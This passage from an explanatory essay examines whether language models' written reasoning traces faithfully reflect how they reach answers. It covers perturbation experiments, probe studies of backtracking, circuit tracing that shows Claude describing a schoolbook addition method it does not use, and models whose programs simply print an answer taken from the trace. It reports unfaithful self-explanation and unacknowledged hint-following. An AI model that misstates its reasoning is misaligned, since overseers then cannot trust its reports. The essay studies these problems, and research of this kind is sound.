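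They conclude that the steps after the jump have little or no effect. But altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, which doesn't quite fit that conclusion. The comparison is also uneven. They removed the rest of the trace when they altered the earlier numbers, so the model had no intact text from which to correct them, but they left the whole earlier part in place when they altered the later ones.

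A step can also matter without changing the answer. In the invented trace, the check on 223 confirms what the model already had, but if 13 had divided 223, the model might have gone back. Adding up a bill a second time is similarly worth doing, even though the total is usually the same. To find out whether a model's checks can catch errors, researchers would have to give it a wrong answer just before the check and see whether it recovers.

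### Whether backtracking reflects a change inside the model

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" could be habits of style. Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces from MMLU. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others.

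The model wrote phrases like "wait" more than twice as often when its activations showed less certainty, which a habit of style alone wouldn't explain. But these phrases also appeared in the confident traces, so the paper's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong. A single "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its mind.

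The timing was less consistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration soon after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA. With GPT-OSS-120B, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts, as they would if writing the doubt down helped to cause the change. The results also varied with how many steps Boppana and colleagues allowed between the reconsideration and the shift. The Python example does show a match, but it isn't typical enough to support a general rule.

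### How a model adds 36 and 59

The methods described so far all infer the computation from its effects. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation through the network by finding which internal features influence which others as the model produces its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit from 6 and 9, which must be 5. Together they give the right total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 92, for example, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and then add the tens.

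The description gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't match the paths the researchers found. The model presumably learned the description from texts that explain addition, and learned to add by training on sums. Broersen makes the same distinction between reciting the rules of chess and playing the game.

The model gave this explanation afterwards, when asked, like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. The case doesn't show that a model which writes "carry the one" *before* answering doesn't use what it has written. Lanham's results on sums suggest that a large model hardly needs a trace to add two numbers but relies more on its trace when it adds sixteen.

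### What written steps make possible

There is a mathematical reason to expect models to rely on their written reasoning when problems are hard. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. The model can therefore perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the question is. But each token it writes becomes part of the input, so the next pass can start from an earlier result.

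Suppose someone lines up five different cups, reads out a long list of swaps, such as first and third, then second and fifth, and asks for the final order. Theorists have proved that, if a widely held conjecture about simple circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this in one pass for lists of every length. A transformer that writes down the order after each swap can, because each step requires only the previous order and the next swap. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any polynomial-time procedure, the kind Aaronson counts as fast.

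Rows of dots can't carry intermediate results forward, because every dot is identical. If a model reliably solves a problem that needs more sequential operations than one pass allows, the tokens it writes must carry some of those results, so the trace helps produce the answer.

The theorem is limited evidence about actual models. It shows that a suitable transformer exists, but training may not find it. A short list of swaps might also fit into one pass. The tokens only need to be usable by the model, so they may not mean what a person would take them to mean. The maze network with swapped traces is a reason for caution here, although nobody has shown that its traces carried intermediate results.

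### Programs that print a stored answer

In some cases the written reasoning produces the answer, even though a program appears to. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied models that had to translate scheduling, logic and planning problems into programs. Their instructions were to leave the solving to the program, so that users could rely on a systematic search instead of the model's own reasoning.

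The three models did much of the solving in their traces anyway. In 85% of 2,000 traces they tried or ruled out possible values, and they usually reached a complete answer before writing the program. Most programs then searched for the answer again from the beginning. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the trace, and only 47 simply printed the answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of those 47, all in Python and all for one task, planning a day of meetings.

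A program that only prints the answer from the trace is a lookup table with a single row. If that answer is right, a test of the output can't distinguish the program from one that searches for the answer. All 26 of the programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed. When the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were. Another 37 of those 84 still printed the same wrong answer as the trace.

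Amonkar and colleagues also replaced the names, times and distances in the problems with placeholders, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. With no particular problem to solve in their traces, the models used 97% fewer tokens on solving, and their programs were at least as accurate as before. The earlier solving was therefore mostly unnecessary for writing a correct program, even though it looked like the reasoning that produced the program.

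If someone moves a meeting from ten o'clock to eleven, a program that searches for a schedule can find a new one, but a program that prints a stored answer will print the old schedule. Supplying new values tests a program much as a fresh challenge tests a prover in Schnorr's protocol.

### What an unfaithful trace defeats

Suppose a model would have called 221 prime, but answers "composite" because a professor says so. Its trace gives only the factors 13 and 17. Like the biased juror, the model has good evidence but doesn't rely on it, so the trace can't show that the model answered for good reasons.

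An unfaithful trace shows that the model's stated reasons aren't the ones its answer rests on. It doesn't show that the answer rests on bad reasons. A professor's word can be a good reason to believe a mathematical claim, and most people know most of their mathematics from teachers and books. Someone who wants to credit the model with other reasons has to find them another way, for example by changing the hint or the model's internal states.

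A reliabilist cares how often this way of answering leads to the truth. Zaman and Srivastava chose their hints at random from the options the model hadn't picked, so a model that follows such hints will often be wrong. Mentioning the professor in the trace would warn the reader but wouldn't make the answers more accurate. Similarly, Claude's mistaken account of how it adds doesn't make its sums any less reliable. A model can also follow its trace faithfully and still reach a wrong answer, as the one in the televisions example did.

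The maze network trained on swapped traces is the clearest case of reliability without stated reasons. After Valmeekam and colleagues gave it further training that rewarded correct solutions, it solved 99.5% of new mazes of the familiar type but still produced no valid traces. A reliabilist could say that it knows the way through those mazes, provided that it has beliefs at all. The same network solved 0.4% of mazes of a more open, cave-like type. Tests on other mazes revealed this limit, which a reader could not have found from the network's traces, valid or not.
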